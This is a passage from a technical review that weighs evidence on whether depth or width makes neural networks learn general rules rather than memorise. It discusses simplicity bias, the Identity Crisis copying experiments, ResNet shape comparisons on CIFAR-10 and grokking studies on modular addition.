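Mingard and colleagues found that ordinary training reached different functions in roughly these proportions, so the method is a reasonable guide to inductive bias, at least for small networks like theirs. It also lets us state the depth hypothesis precisely, which is that depth helps if it makes the rule more likely relative to the other functions that fit the data.

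The main experiment doesn't test the depth hypothesis, because all the networks had ten layers and a hidden width of 40. Mingard and colleagues also distinguish the question of why networks generalise at all from the question of why one design generalises better than another. They address only the first, and the depth hypothesis is about the second.

### What extra layers do to the bias

In tanh networks with large weights, each layer tends to magnify small differences between inputs, a condition physicists call chaotic. With enough layers, similar inputs get unrelated outputs. An infinitely deep tanh network of this kind has a uniform prior over functions, so it has no preference for simple ones (Mingard, 2025, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, doctoral thesis). With small enough weights, each layer shrinks the differences instead, and extra depth pushes the network towards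 giving the same output for every input.

*Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) measured the complexity of untrained networks using frequencies, polynomials and compressibility. It found that their simplicity bias depends on common components such as ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation, which rescales the signal between layers. Only ReLU networks kept the bias at any depth and any size of weights, but this doesn't show that depth strengthens it. Teney and colleagues could also reduce or remove the bias without changing the number of layers, so a depth comparison that also changes the activation function or the starting weights may be measuring the effects of those changes instead.

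A bias towards low-rank solutions is a better candidate for one that grows with depth. The rank of a layer's output is the number of independent directions in which it varies. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites Huh and colleagues, among others, for showing that deep networks are biased towards low rank.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear network, where stacking layers just multiplies their matrices. If each layer passes one direction on at full strength and another at 80%, the second is at 64% after two layers but only 7% after twelve, so in practice the deeper network uses fewer directions. Most of the theory covers linear networks. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes the work on low rank in nonlinear networks as rather sparse.

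For modular addition, a mild preference of this sort could well favour the rule. The angle method needs two directions per frequency, a cosine and a sine, so five frequencies need ten directions. A table that gives each of the 97 answers its own direction needs 97. But a stronger preference would spoil the angle method by leaving only the cosine. The network then couldn't tell 13 from 84, because both have the same cosine on a circle with 97 marks.

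### Simple functions that aren't the rule

It is therefore risky to treat "simple" as meaning "algorithmic". The simplest function is a constant, which ignores its input, and deep image networks trained on a single example sometimes learn one. A network that fits a training set with varied labels cannot have learned a constant, but it may have learned another function that is simpler than the rule. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, the networks with the strongest bias towards simplicity most often learned a function simpler than the correct one. Mingard's thesis also reports that a prior that favours simple functions too strongly underfits many targets.

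How simple a function is also depends on the building blocks used to measure its complexity. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, can be written in one line of code. The thesis includes a toy network whose complexity measure is the length of the shortest formula made by joining "and" clauses with "or". For parity with seven inputs, that formula has to list all 64 odd cases, so by this measure the rule is as complicated as a lookup table. A deeper circuit that combines the inputs in pairs needs only six small operations in three rounds. With ReLU units, the rule is short even in a shallow network, because parity depends only on the sum of the inputs, and seven units in one hidden layer can compute it from that sum.

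Teney and colleagues use modular arithmetic, the standard test of algorithmic generalisation, as an example of a complex function, which networks learn better when the simplicity bias is controlled. By their measures, then, a network must overcome this bias to learn modular arithmetic. Telgarsky's folded tent, with its hundreds of oscillations, would also count as complex.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that hard real-world problems are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so a simple function that appears to solve one is probably a shortcut. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass behind them. It would do well on new photographs from the same collection without memorising anything, but it wouldn't have learned what a cow looks like.

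### Learning as a search for programs

One argument for depth uses a better notion of simplicity. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that weights every program consistent with the data, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can run this learner, but some researchers think deep learning does something similar in practice, by finding short programs built from reusable parts. They point to the angle method in small transformers and to InceptionV1, a large image network in which a detector for dogs' heads combines earlier detectors for eyes, snouts and fur.

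Such a learner would favour rules because a rule can take far fewer bits to specify than a table of answers. Each of the 1,882 training pairs in the modular addition example has 97 possible answers, so an arbitrary table of them takes about 12,400 bits to specify. If a rule needs only 1,000 bits' worth of weights to be set precisely, the other weights can take many values without changing the result. Random weights would then produce the rule about 2^11,400 times as often as a particular table.

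Depth can reduce the number of bits needed to represent a rule, but arbitrary labels take the same number of bits in a network of any shape, as the previous section showed. A procedure with many steps, such as the folded tent, may fit in a small deep network but need an exponentially large shallow one. For rules of this kind, moving from a shallow network to a deep one should therefore favour learning the rule over memorisation.

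The argument assumes that the rule has many steps, and that training reaches functions roughly in proportion to how many weight settings produce them. It also assumes that a program that is short when written as code stays short when it is spread over layers. In an ordinary deep network it often doesn't, because each layer has its own weights, so the network has to learn a separate copy of a loop's body for every repetition, whereas a programmer writes it once.

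If random weights made a layer into a good enough tent once in a thousand tries, a network that runs one layer ten times would compute the folded tent once in a thousand tries, and a stack of ten separate layers would do so once in 10³⁰. A network with one hidden layer would have to place 1,023 bends, and even with a 50% chance of placing each correctly, it would succeed only about once in 10³⁰⁸ tries. These odds are invented, but the order they give the three designs is plausible. On this argument, gwern's skinny networks should beat shallow ones at learning long procedures, and networks that reuse their layers should do better still. Telgarsky's example already has a version that reuses layers, running three distinct units repeatedly, and Merrill and Sabharwal's main constructions also repeat a block of layers with shared weights.

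## Experiments on image networks of different shapes

The theoretical case for depth is strongest for rules that take many steps to compute, but the most direct experiment on memorising and generalising uses a rule that takes almost no steps, copying the input. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to reproduce a single picture, a handwritten 7. They then gave the networks other pictures to test whether they had learned to copy any input or had memorised the 7 and would return it every time.

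Both solutions fit the training picture perfectly. The researchers made sure that every type of network they tested could represent copying, so if a network fails to copy, it is because training found a different solution. The picture came from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Training ran for two million steps without weight decay.

### Fully connected networks

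MLPs with 2,048 units in each hidden layer never learned to copy their input. With a single layer of weights, they turned unfamiliar pictures into something like random noise. With three or more hidden layers, they tended to output the 7, and with nine they did so for almost any input. The deeper networks' memorisation runs against the hypothesis, although the shallow ones didn't generalise either.

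The noise comes from weights that training leaves at their random starting values, as a two-pixel example shows. Suppose the training picture is (1, 0). A single layer multiplies it by a 2 × 2 matrix, and training sets the first column to (1, 0) so that the layer reproduces the picture. The second column keeps its starting values, say (0.3, −0.5), so the unseen picture (0, 1) comes out as (0.3, −0.5). Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that, with one layer, the part of a picture that lies along the training picture comes out correctly and the rest becomes noise.

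Extra layers changed the outcome even in linear networks, where they don't expand what the network can represent. The low-rank bias from the previous section is a plausible reason. A linear network needs only one direction to turn every picture into a multiple of the 7, but it needs 784 directions to copy every 784-pixel picture. So the bias could favour memorisation here, even if it favours the rule in modular addition.

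Most of these comparisons kept the width fixed, so the deeper networks also had more parameters. One exception compared a linear network with three hidden layers of 784 units (2.5 million parameters) to one with a single hidden layer of 2,048 units (3.2 million). The deeper network behaved less like the one-layer case despite being smaller, so depth seems to have mattered more than size.

Weak gradients could also explain the bias towards the 7. In a ReLU network with 11 hidden layers, the weights in the lowest five barely changed during training. But the bias had already appeared in networks with three hidden layers, where Zhang and colleagues did not see this problem.

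Residual connections made a large difference. With one added around every two layers, the networks tended strongly towards copying, although the noise in their outputs grew with depth. The tendency to copy is unsurprising, because a residual connection itself copies its input forward. The results for plain stacks are therefore a poor guide to modern deep networks, nearly all of which have residual connections.

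### Convolutional networks

A layer of a convolutional network computes each point of its output from a small window of its input, using the same weights at every position. The output consists of several maps, called channels, and the number of channels is the network's width. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 5-by-5-pixel windows and 128 channels.

After training on a single image of a 7, networks with up to five convolutional layers copied unfamiliar pictures fairly accurately. Networks of intermediate depth returned something like outlines, and 20-layer networks returned the 7.

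| Type | Layers of weights | Width | Parameters | Output for unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | none hidden | 0.6 million | Mostly noise |
| Fully connected | 10 | 2,048 | 36.8 million | The 7 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 3 | 825 | Damaged copy |
| Convolutional | 5 | 128 | 1.2 million | Good copy |
| Convolutional | 5 | 1,024 | 78.7 million | Good copy |
| Convolutional | 20 | 128 | 7.4 million | The 7 |
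| Convolutional | 20 | 1,024 | 472 million | The 7 |

The wide five-layer network generalised despite having about ten times as many parameters as the 20-layer network with 128 channels, so excess parameters can't explain the memorisation. Very narrow networks also did badly. Two channels are enough in principle to copy a grey picture, but five-layer networks with three channels often lost the middle of it, and three-channel networks with more than eight layers failed to train. ICLR Blogposts' *How does the inductive bias influence the generalization capability of neural networks?*, a commentary on the experiment, recommends adding channels before layers when enlarging a network. It also warns against treating the fully connected and convolutional results as a fair comparison, since the convolutional design already suits a rule that is the same at every pixel.

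These experiments may make the shallow convolutional networks look better than they should. Because the weights are the same everywhere, such a network can tell where it is in a picture only by detecting the border. With a 5-by-5 window, information from the border moves two pixels inwards per layer, so it needs seven layers to reach the middle of a 28-pixel picture. A five-layer network therefore can't learn to draw a 7 in the middle for every input, and may have copied its input partly because it couldn't memorise in this way. The 20-layer networks had enough layers, and their intermediate outputs show the 7 growing inwards from the edges. However, *Identity Crisis* reports some generalisation in networks of up to ten layers, so this limit is probably not the whole explanation.

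Another part of the explanation is that a deep network blurs its input before training. After about eight random convolutional layers, a picture's shapes are no longer visible. To copy its input, a 20-layer network would have to undo this blurring in most of its layers. It can instead fit a single training picture by building the 7 from the border in the last few layers.

A convolutional network also gets far more examples from a single picture than an MLP does. Each of the picture's 784 windows is an example for the same set of weights, and a one-layer network has only 25 weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a single convolutional layer will learn to copy its input if the windows are varied enough.

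### From one picture to 60,000

With two or three training pictures, the deep networks tended to return mixtures of them. When the researchers trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits, the bias towards memorising disappeared in the convolutional networks, and even the deepest, with 24 layers, learned to copy patterns that looked nothing like digits. The fully connected networks learned to copy new digits but still failed on other patterns, at every depth from one layer to ten. These networks have separate weights for every pixel, so what they learn about one part of a picture doesn't carry over to the rest.

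With this much data, the type of layer determined whether a network found the general rule, and depth made little difference. The one-picture result is good evidence that depth can favour memorisation, but only weak evidence that it does so at ordinary dataset sizes. The one-picture results also changed drastically with the starting weights and with the optimiser, the method that turns gradients into weight changes.

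### Photographs at a fixed number of parameters

No one has a short rule for telling cats from dogs in photographs, so the remaining experiments can't test for algorithmic generalisation, but they can show which network shapes do better on unseen pictures. Most train residual networks (ResNets), which are convolutional networks with residual connections, on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

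Park and colleagues trained five ResNets of different shapes with about 50,000 parameters each. The deeper and narrower networks fitted the training data better, as the capacity theorems suggest. Their test accuracy was worse on CIFAR-10 but better on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The networks were too small to fit the data easily, so the gain on SVHN may come simply from the better fit.

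Park and colleagues also trained a grid of networks with 5 to 30 channels and 5 to 50 residual blocks of two convolutional layers each. On CIFAR-10, 15 channels were enough for more than 99% training accuracy. Networks with five channels failed to memorise the data. Once a network could memorise, adding channels raised test accuracy more than adding blocks did. However, the comparison didn't hold the number of parameters constant, so part of this advantage could come from size.

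In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained many ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They didn't match parameter counts, but some of their networks are similar in size, which allows a closer comparison. The parameter counts below assume the standard layout of 16, 32 and 64 channels in three successive stages, and the width column gives the multiplier applied to all three numbers.

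| Depth | Width | Parameters | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | ×1 | 0.65 million | 94.0% | 72.0% |
| 14 | ×2 | 0.68 million | 94.1% | 72.9% |
| 164 | ×1 | 2.6 million | 94.4% | 73.9% |
| 38 | ×2 | 2.2 million | 95.1% | 75.9% |
| 14 | ×4 | 2.7 million | 95.4% | 77.0% |

At around 0.65 million parameters, the two shapes performed nearly equally well. At around 2.6 million, the 14-layer network beat the 164-layer one by three percentage points on CIFAR-100, and the 38-layer network fell in between. All the networks used residual connections and the same training schedule, which may have suited the deepest ones less well. Still, this is a fairly direct test of "skinny" networks on natural images, and they did no better than the wider ones at either size.

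An older paper, *Understanding Deep Architectures using a Recursive Convolutional Network* (2013), found the opposite. With the number of parameters fixed, networks with more layers generally performed better, although test error on CIFAR-10 rose beyond four layers because of overfitting. The paper also tested networks that used the same weights in every layer, so that extra layers added no parameters. These mostly improved with depth too, until CIFAR-10 test error rose at eight layers. The two sets of results are compatible if the first few layers help a great deal and later ones much less.

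### Deepening networks that already fit

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, studied the effect of adding depth beyond what is needed to fit the data. They trained ResNets of 10 to 100 layers, counting the convolutional layers and the final fully connected one, on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Each series had a fixed width of 16, 32 or 64 channels in the first stage. All these networks reached almost zero training loss. As depth increased, test loss first fell and then rose.

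Nichani and colleagues attribute the rise to the greater capacity of deep networks. This is hard to reconcile with their result for width, because widening the networks also adds capacity but lowered the test error. The width result also suggests that the extra parameters didn't cause the rise, although the study didn't match parameter counts. In a series of networks with only eight channels, test loss levelled off instead of clearly rising, but those networks had not fully fitted the training data even at large depths.

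The researchers found the same U-shape in a mathematical model of infinitely wide convolutional networks, fitted to 250 photographs of planes and 250 of trucks. This model has no random starting weights or training difficulties, so neither can cause the U-shape there.

A simpler linear version of the network is biased towards different patterns at different depths, which suggests a better explanation than capacity. When this version averages over the image at the end, a very shallow network mostly responds to averages over large areas, while a very deep one treats each pixel separately and ignores how neighbouring pixels vary together. At some depth in between, the network combines pixels over about the right distance for the task. On this account, test error rises because added depth moves the bias past what suits the data, and the network need not be storing more examples. The best depth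 would then differ between tasks, which fits the opposite results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

*Fit without fear* (2021), a review of networks that fit their training data perfectly, similarly reports that wider networks generally do better than narrower ones, while very deep networks can do worse. At the time, researchers still did not understand the role of depth well.

### Width without extra parameters

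Widening a network normally adds parameters, so the benefit could come from the extra width or the extra parameters. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, separated the two by widening each network while keeping its depth fixed, and removing randomly chosen connections before training to keep the total number of weights the same.

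On ImageNet, ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers, classified 68.0% of the test pictures correctly at its normal width of 64 channels in the first layer, where it has 11.7 million weights. Widening it to 181 channels with all its connections raised the number of weights to 90.7 million and accuracy to 70.9%. A sparse version with 181 channels but only 11.7 million weights reached 70.7%. Widening the network without adding weights therefore gave about nine tenths of the improvement.

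At 256 channels, however, the sparse network's accuracy fell to 70.5%, while the full network reached 71.9%. Training accuracy began to fall at about the same width, so the network had probably become too sparse to train well. The benefit of width was largest on difficult tasks and in small networks that couldn't fit all their training data, where width may have helped with fitting as much as with generalising. Networks that did fit their training data still benefited.

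The effect of extra width also depended on how the researchers kept the number of weights fixed. Widening every other layer and narrowing the rest mostly failed to improve accuracy. Replacing each weight matrix with a product of two smaller ones usually did no better than the original network. The experiments therefore show that a wide network can generalise better than a narrow one with the same depth and number of weights, though not that it always does. This is a problem for any version of the hypothesis in which width itself causes memorisation.

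A smaller experiment makes extra capacity an unlikely explanation for the benefit of width. Golubeva and colleagues trained MLPs with one hidden layer and 3,970 weights on MNIST. The best ReLU networks had 16 or 32 times the original width of five units, with 3% to 6% of the possible connections. Linear networks also improved with width, although widening them expands the range of functions they can represent much less than it does for ReLU networks.

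### Layers that add little

Shape can also affect which pictures a network gets wrong. Nguyen and colleagues compared 100 ResNets of depth 62 and standard width with 100 of depth 14 and double width. The two groups had statistically indistinguishable average accuracy on CIFAR-10, but differed on individual pictures by far more than chance would produce. On ImageNet, they changed either the depth or the width of one stage of a larger ResNet. The accuracy of the deep and wide versions differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, where chance alone would give about 50.

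These differences were small and did not resemble a split between rules and memorisation. The wide networks scored 74.9% on buildings, landscapes and similar scenes, and the deep networks scored 74.6%. On consumer goods, the deep networks scored 72.4% and the wide ones 72.1%. Both scored 81.6% on the 118 classes of dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much each layer changes a network's representation of a picture. They used a score that compares two layers by whether they represent the same pairs of pictures as similar, with 1 meaning that the layers match exactly in this respect. In very deep or very wide networks, long runs of layers had scores close to 1 with one another, a pattern the researchers call block structure.

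The block structure appeared in networks that were large for their dataset. Smaller networks also developed it when the researchers used fewer training pictures, in both the depth and width experiments. Within a block, a single direction accounted for most of the variation between pictures, and the layers passed it on largely unchanged. The representations in a block differed between training runs, while layers outside the blocks learned similar representations across runs and even across networks of different shapes.

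Block structure weakens the idea that a deeper network will use its extra layers for extra steps of computation. The layers in a block still transform their inputs, but the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicted the class from each layer's output hardly improved across the block. The researchers also deleted several of these layers from the middle stage, keeping the residual connections, with little effect on test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, at least, many of the layers in the deepest networks did not contribute to the step-by-step computation that the theoretical case for depth depends on.

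## Grokking experiments that vary depth or width

In grokking experiments on modular addition, unlike experiments on photographs, researchers know which rule to look for. These experiments also help to distinguish two versions of the depth hypothesis, one in which depth makes a network more likely to learn the rule at all and one in which it only changes how long the network takes.

### Why the general solution comes late

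Researchers broadly agree that a grokking network first learns a memorising solution and later a general one that replaces it, but they disagree about what causes the change.

One explanation for grokking is weight decay. Once the training error is close to zero, it has little effect on the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. Suppose a lookup table needs weights whose squares add up to 500, while the rule gives the same training answers with weights whose squares add up to 100. The network can then lower its weight-decay penalty without losing accuracy by gradually moving from the table to the rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* gives an explanation of this kind.

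However, weight decay can't fully explain grokking. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer MLP on modular arithmetic without weight decay. It still grokked, and the overall size of its weights grew during training.

They propose that the delay comes from a change in how the network learns. A network's features are the responses of its hidden units to each input. In "lazy" training, the features stay almost as they were at the random start, and the network fits the examples by combining them differently. The weights move so little that the output changes almost in proportion to the movement:

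$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

Here $w_0$ is the list of starting weights, and the gradient $\nabla_w f$ gives the effect of each weight on the output for input *x*. Random features can fit a training set and still be useless for unseen inputs. In "rich" training, the features change to suit the task, for example into the sines and cosines that solve modular addition.

The size of the output affects which kind of training happens. Suppose a toy network outputs $\alpha uv$, where the weights $u$ and $v$ both start at 1, and training has to raise the output by 1. If $\alpha$ is 1, the product $uv$ must double, so each weight grows by 41%. If $\alpha$ is 1,000, the product only has to reach 1.001, so each weight grows by 0.05% and the network fits its target with its first layer almost unchanged.

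Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on inputs with *D* coordinates, where the correct answer depends on the square of the input's position along one hidden direction. A lazy network needs about *D*² examples, while a network that can discover the direction needs only about *D*. With 100 coordinates, that is 10,000 examples for the lazy network and 100 for the other, ignoring constants. A lazy network with 1,000 examples can fit them all but still do badly on new ones until its features slowly align with the hidden direction. A larger α lengthened the delay before the network generalised, and a small enough α removed it. Changing α also removed grokking in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered.

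The two explanations are compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes weight decay as triggering or speeding up the shift from lazy to rich training, which tends to come much later and less sharply without it. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation unclear.

The evidence for the lazy-to-rich account is weaker for transformers. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out a problem with using α to test it. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² to keep the training steps comparable, which is right for plain gradient descent on squared errors. But transformers usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that already rescales every step, so dividing by α² gives networks with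 a large α much smaller steps and weaker weight decay. When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, a larger α led to *faster* generalisation. They also found that the features changed continuously during training, with no sign of a long static period.

### How width and depth could change the delay

In the usual set-up, wider networks are lazier, because the standard starting weights have roughly the effect of dividing the sum of the hidden units' contributions by √*N*, where *N* is the number of units. To raise the output by 1, each contribution has to change by 0.1 in a network of 100 units, but by only 0.01 in one of 10,000. On the lazy-to-rich account, wide networks should therefore grok later, and an infinitely wide one would never leave the lazy phase.

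This prediction depends on dividing by √*N*, though. Kumar and colleagues divided by *N* instead in their polynomial model. With that scaling, each contribution has to change by 1 at any width, so extra units no longer make the network lazy.

Adding layers could lengthen or shorten the delay before generalisation, depending on the settings, without changing which solution the network eventually reaches. Starting weights that are slightly too large make a deep network's output far too large, which makes its training lazier. But the same weight decay also shrinks a deep network's output faster than a shallow one's.

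### Four, eight and twelve layers on handwritten digits

Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) in *Deep Grokking* trained MLPs with 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST for 100,000 steps. All had 400 ReLU units per layer, so the 12-layer network had roughly three times as many parameters as the 4-layer one. With 5,000 training images, deeper networks took longer to fit the training set and to do well on the test set, and their grokking was more pronounced.

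With 7,000 images, the 4-layer network generalised without significant delay. In the 8- and 12-layer networks, test accuracy rose along with training accuracy, levelled off, and then rose sharply again. In the 12-layer network, both rises came later than in the 8-layer network, and the first levelled off at a clearly lower accuracy.

However, the networks' starting points weren't comparable. To produce grokking, Fan and colleagues multiplied the standard starting weights by 8 at every depth. Ignoring biases, multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by 8 also multiplies its output by 8, so the output of a network with *L* layers grows by a factor of 8^*L*. This is 4,096 for four layers, about 17 million for eight and about 7 × 10¹⁰ for twelve.

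The standard starting weights partly offset this growth. Fan and colleagues used the defaults from the software library PyTorch, with which a ReLU layer shrinks the typical signal to about 41% of its size. Each enlarged layer therefore multiplies the signal by about 3.3, so four layers multiply it by around 110 and twelve by around 1.5 million. The labels stay the same size at every depth, so the deepest network still started with an output thousands of times further from its targets than the shallowest one did.

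The lazy-to-rich account predicts a longer delay from this difference alone. *Position* (2025) describes grokking as a special case of poor initialisation, and lists smaller starting weights among the ways to remove it. In a fairer experiment, the factor would depend on the depth. Doubling the weights of a 12-layer network multiplies its output by 2¹² = 4,096, as does multiplying the weights of a four-layer network by 8. Without such a control, the experiment can't show that depth itself causes the delay.

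Fan and colleagues also measured feature rank, the rank of a layer's output when tiny variations are ignored. When a 12-layer network grokked, its feature rank fell as test accuracy rose. In the two-stage runs, the rank fell at first, rose during the first improvement and fell again during the second. The total size of the weights was much less informative. Two networks of the same depth, trained on different amounts of data, had almost identical weight curves, although only one grokked.

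Within a training run, test accuracy improved as rank fell, but across depths, networks with more low-rank layers took longer to generalise. With 5,000 images, the rank had dropped below 300 in one layer of the 4-layer network, three layers of the 8-layer network and six layers of the 12-layer network. Fan and colleagues suspect that the long series of low-rank layers at the end of a deep network makes its grokking worse. Rank may be useful to monitor, but it is hard to treat it as the cause of either the better accuracy or the longer delay.

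The two-stage pattern also depended on weight decay. In a separate test with 2,000 images, a network with weight decay of 0.005 never generalised, one with 0.01 grokked, and one with 0.05 improved in two stages. With 5,000 images, the network generalised without a delay even at 0.005.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, reached the opposite conclusion about depth, also with MLPs on MNIST. They studied adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to fool the network. A network often learns to resist these changes long after it learns to classify ordinary test images, and the researchers treat this as a form of grokking. This resistance came earlier when they increased the depth from 2 layers to 6 at a width of 200, and also when they increased the depth of a small language model trained on Shakespeare from 6 layers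 to 12.

Humayun and colleagues' explanation concerns the places where a ReLU network's output bends. During training, the bends first concentrate around the training images. Later they move towards the boundaries between classes, making the output smoother around the images and harder to disturb. They report that this shift started earlier in deeper networks, including a set whose starting weights they had multiplied by 8.

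Humayun and colleagues may have reached a different result from Fan and colleagues because they measured resistance to adversarial changes rather than accuracy on new digits. They also used only 1,000 training images and stopped at six layers, and a factor of 8 per layer does far less damage at six layers than at twelve. Neither experiment kept the number of parameters constant. Together, they give no reason to expect adding layers to reliably lengthen or shorten the delay.

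MNIST is also a poor test of the original hypothesis because, as with photographs, experimenters know of no short rule to look for inside the network.

### Two, four and eight layers on modular addition

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) provides the most direct test of depth on a task with a known rule. Manir and Rupa trained MLPs on a fifth of the pairs in addition modulo 97. They counted a network as grokking if it reached 99% test accuracy within 400,000 steps, and repeated each experiment with several random seeds, which set the starting weights.

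Their first two-layer network fitted the training pairs within 1,000 steps and passed 99% accuracy on the test pairs at step 33,000. In between, its test accuracy stayed at about 19.9%. That is about what a lookup table that ignores the order of the two numbers would score, though Manir and Rupa describe it as near chance. Their MLPs add the vectors for the two numbers before the first layer, so *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* are the same input, and the network doesn't have to learn that order is irrelevant.

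At depth 2, four of the five seeds grokked. None did at depth 4, and three of five did at depth 8. Manir and Rupa conclude that a plain four-layer network gets stuck in the memorising solution, and that a deeper network needs residual connections and normalisation to escape it. Their later experiments with four-layer networks make this conclusion hard to accept. The table shows the MLPs that use GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, and gives the mean delay of the runs that grokked.

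| Depth | Width | Learning rate | Weight decay | Fitted training pairs | Grokked | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 72,000 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 4 | 512 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – |
| 4 | 512 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 4 | 512 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 45,600 |
| 8 (residual) | 512 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 33,333 |

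The failed depth-4 networks never reached 99% accuracy on the training pairs, so they can't have been stuck in a memorising solution. In their comparison of activation functions, Manir and Rupa likewise write that weight decay was too strong at these settings for the GELU network to memorise the training set. At width 512, the networks failed completely with a weight decay of 0.002, but with 0.001 they grokked faster than any other MLP in the table.

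At width 256 and with otherwise original settings, depth-4 networks grokked in two of five seeds when ReLU replaced GELU, and in three of five when tanh did. These networks took around 250,000 steps on average. The GELU networks probably failed because a weight decay that suits two layers can be too strong for four.

In the comparison between depths 2 and 8, the deeper network was also twice as wide and added residual connections, layer normalisation and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step. It had at least 2.2 million parameters, against about 180,000 for the two-layer network. If it had done much better, we couldn't have told which of these changes was responsible.

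Networks of depth 2 and depth 8 did about equally well. Among the runs that grokked, the median delay was 29,000 steps at depth 2 and 28,000 at depth 8. The mean at depth 2 was much higher, at 72,000 steps, because one seed took 210,000. With only five seeds per depth, the difference between four successes and three is too small to show that either depth groks more reliably.

Singh and colleagues showed that normalisation can change the grokking delay at a fixed depth. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and varied only where they applied layer normalisation. Grokking was fastest when they normalised only the input to the MLP, followed by the inputs to both attention and the MLP, then the input to attention alone, and then no normalisation. When they normalised only the signals that determine the attention weights, the network didn't generalise within 10,000 passes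 through the data.

Singh and colleagues trace much of this effect to the size of the vectors entering the MLP. While memorising, a network without normalisation relied heavily on these sizes to fit its training examples, so removing them made memorising harder. They report similar findings for three-layer transformers. All the normalised variants that generalised learned circular representations of the numbers, so the choice of normalisation changed the speed of learning more than the kind of solution.

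Manir and Rupa looked for the same circular representations in their own networks by breaking the table of number vectors into the frequencies that the angle method uses. In a four-layer GELU network that had grokked, the five strongest frequencies held 74.7% of the signal. The figure was 75.6% for a ReLU network and 98.5% for a one-layer transformer, although one of the transformer's five was frequency zero, a constant that carries no information about the number. This is probably the paper's most useful result for the depth hypothesis, because a plain four-layer network and a one-layer transformer both learned solutions based on circles, so neither depth prevents a network from learning the rule.

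### Wider networks reach the rule too

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) varied the width of two-layer networks learning modular addition. The hidden units square their input instead of applying ReLU, which makes the mathematics tractable. Networks of every width they tried eventually generalised, whereas very wide ones should have had trouble if width encouraged memorising.

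The solutions were not equally simple, though. Singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models with redundant parameters, measures a solution's complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the weight settings with error at most ε above the minimum fill a volume roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ for small ε, so halving ε divides that volume by about $2^{\lambda}$. A small λ means that many nearby settings work almost as well, so the solution constrains fewer of the weights. If no parameters are redundant, λ is half the number of parameters.

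For addition modulo *p* with *K* hidden units, Cullen and colleagues derived a reference value for the trained network:

$$\lambda=\tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$$

With *p* = 53 and 1,024 units, the formula gives λ = 80,896. This is close to half the network's 3*pK* = 162,816 weights, or 81,408, so the formula counts almost every weight as having a distinct effect. A trained network may have a lower value, and Cullen and colleagues present the formula only as a generic reference. In their measurements, λ did rise in proportion to width.

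This suggests that wider networks learn a less compact solution, spread over more independent units. If a wide network found the same compact solution as a narrow one and left the remaining units unused, λ would stay about the same at every width. The wider networks weren't just memorising, since they also answered the unseen pairs.

Cullen and colleagues also tracked λ during training, in 100 runs with 1,024 units. It rose to a peak and then fell as the network began to generalise, which they interpret as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler general one. Their formulas alone don't predict that the memorising solution has the higher λ. For memorising with a fixed first layer, they give a λ of at most ½*pK*, or 27,136 here, well below the 80,896 for the general solution. The general solution could still have the lower λ if the trained network effectively used fewer than about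 a third of its units, but the evidence for this order so far comes from the measured curves.

The experiments also provide little evidence on whether wide networks grok later, as the lazy-to-rich account would predict for the usual set-up. Humayun and colleagues found that the delayed rise in accuracy on adversarial examples came sooner in wider networks, both when they increased the width of three-layer MLPs on MNIST from 20 units to 2,000 and when they quadrupled the width of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. However, the wider networks also had more parameters, and robustness may respond to width differently from ordinary test accuracy.

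Manir and Rupa propose that a network groks when the typical size of its weights falls below a threshold set by its width. Five networks of width 512 grokked at a typical weight of between 0.016 and 0.025, while one of width 256 grokked at 0.07. But the narrower network was also the only two-layer MLP in the comparison, and each kind of network was trained only once. Weight decay shrank the weights in all six runs, so grokking at similar weight sizes doesn't show that reaching those sizes caused the grokking. The network that Kumar and colleagues trained without weight decay grokked while its weights grew, which is a counterexample to any general threshold of this kind.

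### Sentences that fit two rules

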